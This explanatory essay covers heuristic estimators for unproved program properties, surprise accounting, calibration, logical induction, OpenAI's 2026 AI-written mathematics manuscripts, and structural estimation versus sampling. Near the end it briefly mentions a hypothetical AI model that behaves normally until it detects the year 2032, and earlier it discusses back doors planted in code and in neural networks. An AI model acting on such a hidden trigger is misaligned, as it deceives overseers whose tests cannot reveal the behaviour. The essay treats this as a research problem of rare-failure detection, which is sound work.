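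An estimator would therefore give lemmas A and B a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This figure seemed doubtful earlier because one mistake might affect both groups of inputs, but now it is provisional. If an engineer points out that both groups run through the same subroutine, the estimator should revise the number accordingly.

Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs. But a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N grows. If we also treat the pairs as independent of each other, the probability that there are infinitely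 many is 1.

Further arguments adjust the estimate. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Considering divisibility by 3, 5 and other primes lowers the likelihood by smaller amounts. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. With these corrections, and using the density of primes at each number instead of only at N, the estimate for pairs below one million is about 8,250, compared with an actual count of 8,169.

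Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. For example, the method predicts one or two twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. It can also be wrong because it left out a relation that someone may later find. If we had asked about primes that differ by 1, the same calculation would again have predicted infinitely many pairs with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Philosophers call reasoning defeasible if new considerations can overturn it. Christiano and colleagues stress that the estimator's probabilities cover only chance, not the possibility that a new argument will overturn them.

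The reason to accept this risk is that a proof has to rule out every relation that could matter, including ones nobody suspects. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that it is often infeasible to prove that something has no hidden structure. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of pi to be 0, but nobody has proved it.

### The 20-bit program with a hash

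Hash functions are similar because they scramble their input so thoroughly that the output looks random, which makes it hard to prove much about them. Christiano and colleagues consider SHA-256, a widely used hash function with a 256-bit output, and ask whether any 256-bit input produces an output of all zeros. If we assume that the inputs to each step of the calculation are independent, essentially every intermediate bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If we also assume that the output bits are independent of each other, and that the outputs for different inputs are independent, the probability that at least one input gives all zeros is about 63%.

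To apply this reasoning to the 20-bit program, suppose the code the verifier could not analyse computes a 24-bit hash of the input and triggers the error only if the hash equals one fixed value.

1. There are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 possible hash values. If they are equally likely, each unresolved input fails with probability 1/16,777,216.
2. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 unresolved inputs, so the expected number of failures is 2¹⁶/2²⁴, or 1/256.
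3. If the hashes of different inputs are independent, the probability that no input fails is (1 − 1/16,777,216)^65,536, or about 99.6%.

The failure probability for each unresolved input now comes from the code. Earlier, the engineer had to make it up, and the answer ranged from 0.1% to 99% depending on her choice.

Suppose someone then shows that the hash function can produce only 2¹⁸ = 262,144 different values, including the fixed value. If those values are equally likely, each unresolved input fails with probability 1/262,144. The expected number of failures rises to 1/4, and the probability that the property holds falls to about 78%. If the fixed value had not been among the 2¹⁸, the same analysis would have proved the property.

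Other arguments can change the probability that the property holds without changing the expected number of failures. Suppose the hash function ignores the last bit of the input, so failing inputs come in pairs. The expected number of failures is still 1/256, because it doesn't depend on whether inputs fail independently. But the chance of any failure is half as large, so the property holds with probability 99.8%.

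Running the program also counts as an argument. If the engineer runs 3,000 of the unresolved inputs and none fails, the expected number of failures drops by 3,000/65,536, or about 5%, because those inputs are now known to pass. A tester would also treat the 3,000 successes as evidence about the other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call that step inductive, and are mainly interested in "deductive" estimators, which omit it. They want the estimate to follow from the structure of the code, so that it helps explain why the program behaves as it does.

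### What a good estimator should satisfy

Nobody has yet written an estimator that handles all of these arguments properly. To guide the search, Christiano and colleagues list six properties that it should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. For instance, the expected failures among inputs beginning with 11110 and those beginning with 11111 should add up to the expected failures among all inputs beginning with 1111.
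- Anyone who can prove that X is at least 0 can turn the proof into an argument that keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- An irrelevant argument doesn't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

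The properties about irrelevant arguments and unrelated quantities are still informal, because nobody has defined precisely what makes an argument irrelevant or two quantities related.

Simple estimators fail even on small examples. One such estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower limits and returns the midpoint. For the 20-bit program it would report 32,768 failing inputs, halfway between 0 and 65,536. It is also inconsistent. Let A and B be two bits about which we know nothing. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they add up to 1. But the only limits we can prove for each product are 0 and 1, so the midpoint estimator gives each one half, and its estimates add up to 2. The presumption of independence gives each product a quarter, and these estimates correctly add up to 1.

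Presuming independence everywhere isn't good enough either. We can break a program's calculations down into a circuit of simple operations, called gates, such as AND and OR. We can then estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 by working through the gates and treating the inputs to each as independent. Christiano and colleagues show a circuit with three input bits where this gives 30/64, or about 47%, but the true figure is 25%. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input.

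They also tried an improved version for circuits that add and multiply ordinary numbers, in which arguments specify which correlations to track. This version sometimes gave a negative estimate for the average of a squared number, which can't be negative. In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties.

In 2024, Christiano and colleagues described an algorithm from Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis that meets two of these requirements. The algorithm estimates how often a circuit outputs 1. It handles sums correctly and respects proofs because it lists the constraints its estimates must obey and finds numbers that obey them all. But its estimates can change when someone adds an uninformative argument, so these two requirements alone don't ensure that an estimate is reasonable.

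### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper looks for a further requirement to narrow the search. If I expect that I will raise my estimate tomorrow, I should raise it today. In probability theory this is the law of iterated expectations, which makes the average of my possible future estimates equal to my present one. Christiano and colleagues propose a version for heuristic estimators. If Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set taken from it, then

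G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In the square-root example, the estimate is 90.5 when only the first digit has been calculated. The estimator's prediction of its output after the second digit is calculated should also be 90.5, even though the actual answer turns out to be 90.

For another example, suppose an argument shows that the hash in the hashed program takes only 2¹⁸ of the 2²⁴ possible values, without showing which ones. The fixed value is among them with probability 1/64. If it is, the expected number of failures is 1/4, and otherwise 0. The average is 1/64 × 1/4 = 1/256, the same as before. A later argument that identifies the values will move the estimate up or down, but nobody can say in advance which.

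A related requirement, error orthogonality, is that the estimator's errors be uncorrelated with any other estimate it could make from the same arguments. For instance, if its estimates of Y tended to be too low when its estimates of X were high, adding a multiple of the X estimate to the Y estimate could make the Y estimate more accurate.

Christiano and colleagues still find these requirements appealing but see two difficulties in using them. First, an estimator might satisfy them by detecting questions about its own output and returning the required answer, without reasoning any better about anything else. Second, the requirements give little guidance on handling simple questions, because even their simplest case involves the estimator's own code.

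They therefore tried replacing the estimator's opinion of its own errors with its actual errors over a collection of problems. Let Y now be a quantity drawn at random from some distribution, let f(Y) be the estimate, and let X be something easy to calculate that may help to predict Y. The estimate is X-accurate if the average of

(Y − f(Y)) × X

is zero. When X is always 1, this means only that the errors average out to zero. In general, it means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate can't reduce its average squared error.

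For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with average 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ leaves an error of 2c₁, which averages zero and is independent of the estimate. But the error times c₁ averages 2, so the estimate isn't c₁-accurate, and adding 2c₁ would improve it.

### Where the accuracy condition failed

In principle, arguments can be combined by optimizing for accuracy. Each argument yields an estimate, and linear regression finds the weighted sum of those estimates with the smallest average squared error. Christiano and colleagues tested this on two mathematical problems.

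One was to find the average product of several correlated random numbers that follow bell curves centred on zero. With four numbers, the answer is a sum of three terms, one for each way of dividing them into pairs. With twenty, there are 654,729,075 terms. A quick estimate adds up a convenient subset of the terms. Combining two such estimates by regression requires counting the terms they share, and Christiano and colleagues proved that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a large logic puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast method. They conjecture that no fast way of combining the estimates is exactly accurate.

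Approximate accuracy is easier to achieve. They give an algorithm that estimates the overlap by sampling terms at random, and prove that it runs reasonably fast as long as the estimates are not too close to redundant. The algorithm may take far too long if two estimates each cover an enormous number of terms and differ in only one. They leave open whether another algorithm could handle every case.

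The other problem concerned the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply them together, and add up the products for every possible choice. Christiano and colleagues had three quick estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. They used regression to combine these into an accurate estimate, but it could be negative even for a table with no negative entries, which can't have a negative permanent. This can happen when every entry is 0 except for a single 1.

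A more natural way to combine the three estimates for such tables is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the estimate from the grand total. This method follows from a presumption of independence and never gives a negative answer, but as far as the researchers know, it isn't accurate over any natural collection of tables. Requiring accuracy therefore rules out the combination that seemed most reasonable and favours one that can give obviously wrong answers.

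They concluded that accuracy was not the right requirement. They objected more broadly that it depends on an arbitrary choice of distribution. The engineer would have the same problem, because she would have to decide which collection of programs hers belongs to. As of October 2024, they had not found a formal version of the principle that satisfied them, and had become interested in a different approach based on statistical models of what happens inside neural networks.

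### Surprise accounting

A separate problem is how to judge whether an argument is any good. ARC's method is to measure how surprising a fact remains once we have an explanation for it, and to add a charge for the explanation itself:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise. The explanation adds its own surprise, which depends on how many things in it worked out by chance. A lower total means a better explanation.

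ARC works through a circuit with eight input bits that seems to output TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output could equally well have been FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. It falls as we notice more about the circuit:

| What we have noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
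| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, which leaves 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 78%. This saves 15 bits but takes 15 bits to describe, so the total barely changes. The last observation is that one half is always the opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and the explanation becomes a proof.

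The method can also help us decide when to stop looking for a better explanation. The circuit's designer built one half at random and then made the other half its opposite, so there was probably nothing more to find. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with how much deliberate design went into producing the fact. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

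Surprise accounting explains something already known to be true, but the engineer doesn't know whether her property is true. She could use the method to explain 3,000 successful tests, which have a surprise of 3,000 bits if each test was equally likely to pass or fail. The argument that a failure requires a 24-bit match removes almost all of that surprise. So does the argument that the hash takes only 2¹⁸ values, since only about one input in 262,144 would then fail. But the first argument gives the property a probability of 99.6%, and the second gives it 78%.

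### What replaces calibration?

Christiano and colleagues write that heuristic estimates "are subject to revision and need not be calibrated". If an estimate accounts only for chance, and not for arguments that nobody has found yet, then claims estimated at 99% may well be true less than 99% of the time.

One of their own examples shows how large the gap can be. The kind of reasoning used for twin primes gives a probability of 1 that the equation a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers. The solutions should be rare, with about three among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, an outcome that had about a 5% chance under the estimate. Every large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of infinitely many falls from 1 to 0.

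The method has also outperformed expert opinion. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but the heuristic argument predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

Instead of calibration, Christiano and colleagues ask for the coherence properties above and a kind of stability. For many questions, mathematicians have a heuristic argument that they would be very surprised to see overturned. A good estimator should accept that argument and stay close to its answer, even if someone adds misleading arguments later. For SHA-256, an argument that changed the estimate by even 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major discovery in codebreaking. The researchers planned to keep a private collection of such cases for testing proposed estimators. ARC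 similarly hopes to reach robust conclusions by having "searched thoroughly enough for structure".

An estimator could meet these standards, which concern the quality of its reasoning, and still give probabilities that are too high for real software. Showing that heuristic arguments are widely available isn't enough either. From a sample of Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory, Christiano and colleagues guess that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they warn against taking the figure too seriously. The figure doesn't measure how often such arguments turn out to be right.

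Someone who has to decide whether to ship the program therefore needs one more number. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that the hash has the weakness described above. Her probability that no input fails is then

0.95 × 99.6% + 0.05 × 77.9%, or about 98.5%.

Most of the remaining doubt comes from the possible weakness, not from chance. The 5% might be too low. Christiano and colleagues note that cryptographers work hard to find simple functions without exploitable structure, and that just choosing something that looks random rarely works. She could reasonably use a much smaller number for a well-studied hash function than for one a colleague wrote last week.

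She should also consider who wrote the program. A malicious programmer could pick one unresolved input, calculate its hash, and use the result as the fixed value. The property would then certainly be false, but the estimate would still be 99.6%, because it is calculated on the assumption that the fixed value is unrelated to the inputs. She could find the failing input by trying all 65,536 cases, but would have no practical way to find it if the program used a 256-bit hash and the input were long and secret. ARC expects a similar problem with neural networks, and therefore wants to build the explanation during training so that the explanation can account for any back door.

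A heuristic estimate is useful for deciding where to look next. If one branch of a program has an estimate of 99.6% and another has 78%, the engineer should probably examine the second first. But to rely on the 99.6% itself, she would need to know how often properties with similar estimates have turned out to be true. A logical inductor, which learns from the success of past predictions, might help. Christiano and colleagues point out that it would not give a good heuristic argument the right weight at first, but would rely on such arguments after they had predicted well. For software, this would require a large record of estimates for properties that someone later proved or refuted.

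## Whether confidence in a single mathematical fact can be calibrated

Before relying on an estimate that a property is 99.6% likely to hold, an engineer would want to know how often properties with similar estimates have turned out to be true. That frequency can only be measured over a group of properties, so someone has to choose which others to group with hers.

### The reference-class objection

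Suppose her company has a record of 1,000 properties that its verifier left unresolved and engineers later settled by other means. Of these, 800 were true. The record includes 200 properties of programs that compute hashes, of which 120 were true. It also includes 50 properties of code by the colleague who wrote her program, of which 45 were true. Her property belongs to all three groups, so the record supports a probability of 80%, 60% or 90%, depending on which group she uses.

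She might prefer to look only at hash programs by that colleague, but there may be just two of them. If she keeps adding details, the class will eventually contain only her own property, and the frequency will be 0 or 1. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

The problem also affects ordinary predictions, such as whether a particular house will burn down this year, but a sceptic can argue that it is worse in mathematics. Chance can decide which of two houses with identical records burns down, whereas the program's code already determines whether the property holds. On this view, "90%" describes the company's records and how the engineer chose to sort them, not the property.

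### Bets and scores

One answer is to treat confidence as a betting price. If the engineer would pay up to 90p for a ticket that pays £1 if no input fails, then she is 90% confident in this one property, and she doesn't need a reference class. Running the remaining cases would settle the bet. But the price doesn't show whether her confidence is justified. Another engineer could offer 20p for the same ticket, and as long as each keeps their other prices consistent, a gambler could not make a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) against either of them.

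Scoring rules go further, because they compare a stated probability with what turns out to be true. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and a lower score is better. Suppose the engineer believes that her property is 90% likely to hold, and considers reporting a different number:

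| Reported probability | Score if true | Score if false | Score she should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

She expects the best score if she reports what she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this feature proper.

Scores also reward a tool for distinguishing more likely properties from less likely ones, which calibration does not measure. If 80% of the properties in a collection are true, a tool that reports 80% for every property is calibrated and has an average score of 0.16. If another tool reports 96% for half of the properties and 64% for the rest, and both figures match the frequencies, it is equally well calibrated, but the average score improves to about 0.134.

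The Brier score distinguishes too little between very high probabilities. If a property turns out to be false, a forecaster who said 99% gets a penalty of 0.980 and one who said 99.99% gets 0.9998. The logarithmic score measures the surprise of the outcome in bits, as ARC does when it judges explanations. Under this score, the first forecaster's penalty is about 6.6 bits and the second's is about 13.3.

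We can compare two forecasters by adding up their scores over a list of properties, without sorting the list into classes. This answers part of the objection. But someone still has to choose the list, and a forecaster who does well on device drivers may do badly on cryptography.

### What logical induction proves about calibration

In theory, logical inductors avoid the need to choose one class. A logical inductor gives sentences prices that change from day to day, and no quickly computable strategy for betting at those prices can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proves several theorems about how well these prices match the truth.

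The theorems concern an endless list of sentences, such as "program n never triggers an error" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. We look at the price of the n-th sentence on day n. A slower process of deduction settles it later, perhaps much later.

The calibration theorem implies that if the inductor prices infinitely many sentences at, say, about 80%, and the proportion of them that are true converges, that proportion converges to about 80%. If it converged to 90% instead, a trader could make unlimited profit by repeatedly buying tickets for 80p that were worth 90p on average.

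Calibration alone is easy to fake. Suppose a forecaster has given 80% to 100 statements and only 50 of them are true. The forecaster can add 150 statements that are certainly true, give each of them 80% as well, and end up with 200 true statements out of 250, which is exactly 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore also prove a stronger result about bias. We choose a weight w between 0 and 1 for each sentence, and calculate

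bias = sum of w × (price − truth) / sum of w,

where truth is 1 or 0. Weights of 1 and 0 simply pick out a class of sentences. If the bias settles down as the list grows, it settles at zero. This holds for every rule that a program can compute quickly from the list and the prices, provided that the weights add up to infinity and don't jump suddenly when a price changes slightly.

This is a good reply to the reference-class objection, because the engineer wouldn't have to choose between the hash programs and her colleague's programs. If a quick program can recognise both classes, and the frequency of truth in each converges, the inductor's probabilities eventually become unbiased on both.

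### A billion sentences with one truth value

The fraction of true sentences in a list doesn't always converge as the list grows. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a cluster are true if a certain digit of pi is even, and false if it is odd. The digits are so far out that nobody can compute them in time.

A sensible reasoner gives every sentence 50%. If the cluster of a billion turns out to be true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, because the earlier clusters contain only about 111 million, and the reasoner looks badly underconfident. If a later cluster turns out to be false, at least 90% of the sentences up to that point are false, and the reasoner looks badly overconfident. It looks well calibrated only at the rare moments when the running proportion of true sentences passes through 50%.

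The same thing can happen with software. If a verifier gives each of 10,000 properties a 90% chance of holding, but they all depend on one shared library, they will probably all hold or all fail, so the 10,000 results amount to little more than one observation.

Another theorem handles such cases by selecting only sentences far enough apart that a quick computation can settle each one before the inductor has to assign a probability to the next. The bias on that selection always goes to zero. For the shared library, this would mean predicting one property and settling it before predicting another. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that a logical inductor learns to give the sentences in the clusters a probability of about 50%, as long as the digits are hard to predict.

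### What the theorems require

The calibration theorems apply only to sentences that the axioms prove or refute. The property of the 20-bit program is such a sentence, but some properties of programs that accept any whole number are not.

Calibration can also be checked only on properties that have been settled, and those settled first may be a misleading sample. Suppose 80 of 100 unresolved properties are true, and a forecaster gives each of the 100 an 80% chance of being true. A year later, engineers have disproved 15 of the 20 false properties by finding errors in the programs, but have proved only 15 of the 80 true ones. Half of the settled properties are false, so the forecaster looks overconfident even though 80% was the right figure.

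A more serious limitation is that the theorems give no bound on how long any of this takes. A logical inductor remains one even if we change its prices on any finite number of days, so it could print 99% for every property for the first million days without violating the theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that is a logical inductor, but they call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They show that calibration on logical facts is a consistent goal and that a program can reach it eventually. An engineer whose verifier returns UNKNOWN would still need a measured record of its past estimates to know whether it had reached that goal.

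### Pólya's conjecture

A long record can mislead too. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that for every n ≥ 2, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. Repeated factors count separately, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 has three, and 1 has none. For n = 10, the conjecture just holds, because five of the numbers (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8) have an odd number and five have an even number.

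Pólya's conjecture holds for every n up to 906,150,256 and fails at 906,150,257. Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it must fail somewhere, and Minoru Tanaka found the smallest counterexample in 1980.

Suppose someone starts by giving the conjecture even odds and, if it is false, considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she treats the cases as independent, after checking every n up to 906,150,256 without finding a counterexample she will put the chance that the conjecture is false at about one in 906 million.

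The cases depend heavily on one another. When n goes up by one, the lead of the "odd" numbers over the "even" ones changes by exactly one, so a large lead guarantees that many of the next cases will hold. After n = 586, the "odd" numbers stay ahead until the two counts are equal at n = 906,150,256. Nearly all of the 906 million confirmations therefore come from a single long lead, and are more like one of the clusters above than separate tests.

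Counting cases also ignores other kinds of evidence. In 1942, Albert Ingham showed that the conjecture would imply surprising relations between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the primes. So mathematicians had a reason to doubt the conjecture long before anyone found a counterexample.

Someone who predicted only the next case, with 99.9% confidence each time, would have done very well. The mistake was to be just as confident that every case would hold, and a property like "no input triggers an error" is true only if every case holds.

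### Measured calibration on mathematical claims

The best-known measurements concern AI models that judge their own answers. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on other kinds of problem, including multiplication and division. Its stated confidence was well calibrated on the familiar problems and moderately calibrated on the new ones. In the same year, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked models how likely their own answers were to be correct, on tasks that included school mathematics and short Python functions. The larger models' probabilities were fairly well calibrated, but models trained to predict whether they could answer a question correctly were less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

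These results show that a program can learn useful confidence in logical facts, since the answer to a multiplication is as fixed as a digit of pi. But the models are now very old, and they were tested on questions whose answers people could easily check. Good calibration on school mathematics may not carry over to properties that a verifier has already failed to prove.

There is less evidence about harder claims. Huang proposed that a prover could learn its probabilities by playing a game against itself, in which the players try to work out which possibilities are consistent, but left building and testing it to others. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents its model's attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a test of whether AI systems can prove research-level results, and notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Calibration is therefore hard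 to measure, because an expert has to check the outcome of every prediction, and ten predictions would be too few anyway.

*Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that when its author, a mathematician, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about a set of new AI-written results, the model called at least one of them "a serious hallucination". Even if someone later confirms or refutes that result, we can't use a single verdict without a probability to judge how far to trust the model's next one.

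### The 722 manuscripts as a test set

The new results came from a much larger collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts, which OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model had largely written the manuscripts, which cover 372 families of related results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

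OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof might contain errors, and one such error soon became known. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), it also revised 14 others, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims.

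The three withdrawals make up 0.4% of the manuscripts, and the withdrawals and revisions together make up 2.4%. The true share with errors may be much higher, because experts had read few of the manuscripts closely. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

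Anyone could turn such expectations into a calibration test by assigning a probability now to each manuscript without a Lean proof and scoring those probabilities later. OpenAI has said it will keep adding Lean proofs, so more of the probabilities should become possible to score. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that OpenAI also keeps earlier versions public when it corrects a manuscript. Nobody could therefore quietly replace a wrong claim with a right one.

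However, the manuscripts are not a fair sample of mathematical problems. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A forecaster who did well on this selection might do badly on the problems the model failed to solve. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish those problems too.

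The forecasters would also have to agree on what they were predicting. The sign error ruined a proof, but the theorem may still be true, so the forecasters would need to give separate probabilities for "this proof is correct" and "this theorem is true". The second probability matters more to an engineer with an unresolved property.

Even a Lean proof may address a slightly different question from the intended one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. Forecasters could avoid some disputes by stating each theorem in Lean before giving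 it a probability.

Finally, the 722 manuscripts are not independent tests, since one mistake invalidated three of them. It would be safer to count each of the 372 families once, though even separate families may share a mistake.

### When experts are confident

Later that month, OpenAI said its system had proved the exponential time hypothesis false, a result that may show how far mathematicians can trust a shared belief. The hypothesis implies that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether certain logical formulas can be made true, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. According to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*, hundreds of research papers have used the hypothesis to establish limits on other algorithms.

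OpenAI says it used Lean to check its claimed disproof of the exponential time hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on running time than the paper does, but one that would still refute the hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that nobody independent had validated the result as of late October. Two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to lead the review.

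If the proof survives, the hypothesis is false, and anyone who gave it 95% will get a poor Brier score of about 0.90. That wouldn't show that they were badly calibrated, because one in twenty such beliefs should turn out to be false. To judge their calibration, we would need a list of the other conjectures they were 95% sure of, written down before anyone settled them. Mathematicians seldom keep such lists, and people remember famous surprises better than conjectures that turned out as expected.

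### An experiment for program properties

Software would be easier to study than research mathematics, because verifiers produce unresolved properties in large numbers. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Collect programs from 1,000 separate projects on which a verifier returned UNKNOWN after a fixed time, such as 900 seconds. Choose one unresolved property from each project at random.
2. Ask each forecaster for a probability that the property holds, and publish the probabilities before anyone tries harder to settle it. The forecasters could include engineers, language models and heuristic estimators, along with a simple rule that gives every property the success rate from earlier projects.
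3. Try to settle every property with far more computing time, other verifiers and proofs by hand.
4. Score all the forecasts, and compare each forecaster with the simple rule.

Choosing properties at random stops the organisers from picking ones that suit one forecaster, and drawing them from separate projects makes it less likely that many depend on the same mistake. If 300 independent properties each have a 90% chance of holding, the share that holds should usually fall within about 3.4 percentage points of 90%. If the properties came in groups of ten that all held or all failed together, the margin would be about 11 points, and the experiment could hardly distinguish 90% from 80%.

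Some properties would remain unresolved. Leaving them out would repeat the mistake of scoring only the easy ones, so the organisers should report the best and worst cases. Suppose a forecaster assigned a 90% probability to each of 300 properties, of which 255 proved true, 15 proved false and 30 remained open. The true share is then between 85% and 95%, which is consistent with good calibration but also with being five points too confident.

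To test the reference-class objection, the sceptic could name classes, such as hash programs or code by new employees, before the forecasts are collected. If a forecaster's 90% claims held about 90% of the time in each class, and its scores beat the simple rule's, the sceptic would have much less reason to object to its probabilities for similar properties. But if its 90% claims held only 60% of the time for hash programs, the engineer with the 20-bit program would be right to ignore its overall record.

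The experiment would be far too small to check the highest probabilities. By the same rule of thumb as for testing, supporting a confidence of 99.99% would take about 30,000 independent claims, all true.

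## Whether reasoning from structure beats testing

A simpler alternative to heuristic estimators is to run the program on random inputs and count how often the property holds. If testing gives equally good estimates for the same amount of computing, deduction that stops short of a proof adds little.

Reasoning from structure and testing can be compared only on quantities that both can estimate, such as a failure probability or an average output. Most experiments so far have used neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Nobody wrote these programs line by line, so they are a demanding test of reasoning from structure.

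### Where sampling must fail

Sampling accuracy depends on the number of runs and hardly at all on how complicated the system is. If a program fails about half the time, 10,000 random runs will usually estimate its failure probability to within a percentage point, whether the program has ten lines or a trillion weights.

Testing is less reliable for estimating the probability of rare events. If a failure has probability 10⁻⁹ per run, there is a 99.9% chance that it never occurs in a million runs. If it does occur, the estimate will be at least a thousand times too high.

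ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which structure helps. A catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Detecting it would take about 10¹⁸ random runs, but estimating the three conditions separately would take only about three million. This saving depends on independence. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

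Counting sudoku grids shows how much arguments from structure can vary in quality. Fewer than one in 10⁵⁵ random ways of filling the 81 squares is valid, so sampling is useless. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) treats all 27 rows, columns and boxes as independent and estimates about 0.00003 valid grids. Starting from grids whose boxes are already correct raises the estimate to about 15,000. The true number is about 6.67 × 10²¹. Both estimates ignore how rows that pass through the same boxes constrain one another. Counting the valid combinations of these rows exactly, and assuming independence only between the row constraints and the column constraints, gives about 6.66 × 10²¹.

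Rare failures also matter because they may become common later. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a hypothetical AI model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests on today's inputs would almost never trigger the abnormal behavior.

### Proofs about small transformers

A proof can use structure too. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. In their main experiments, the networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained networks from 151 random starting points and devised 102 proof strategies, each of which calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights.

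The most laborious strategy is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which gives its exact accuracy. If each input had ten numbers instead of four, there would be more than a billion billion inputs. Shorter proofs rely on how the network works. It attends most to the largest number in the input and copies that number to the output. A proof can therefore check small combinations of numbers and assume the worst about how the rest of the input interferes. This takes much less computing but guarantees a lower accuracy, because the worst cases may never occur together.

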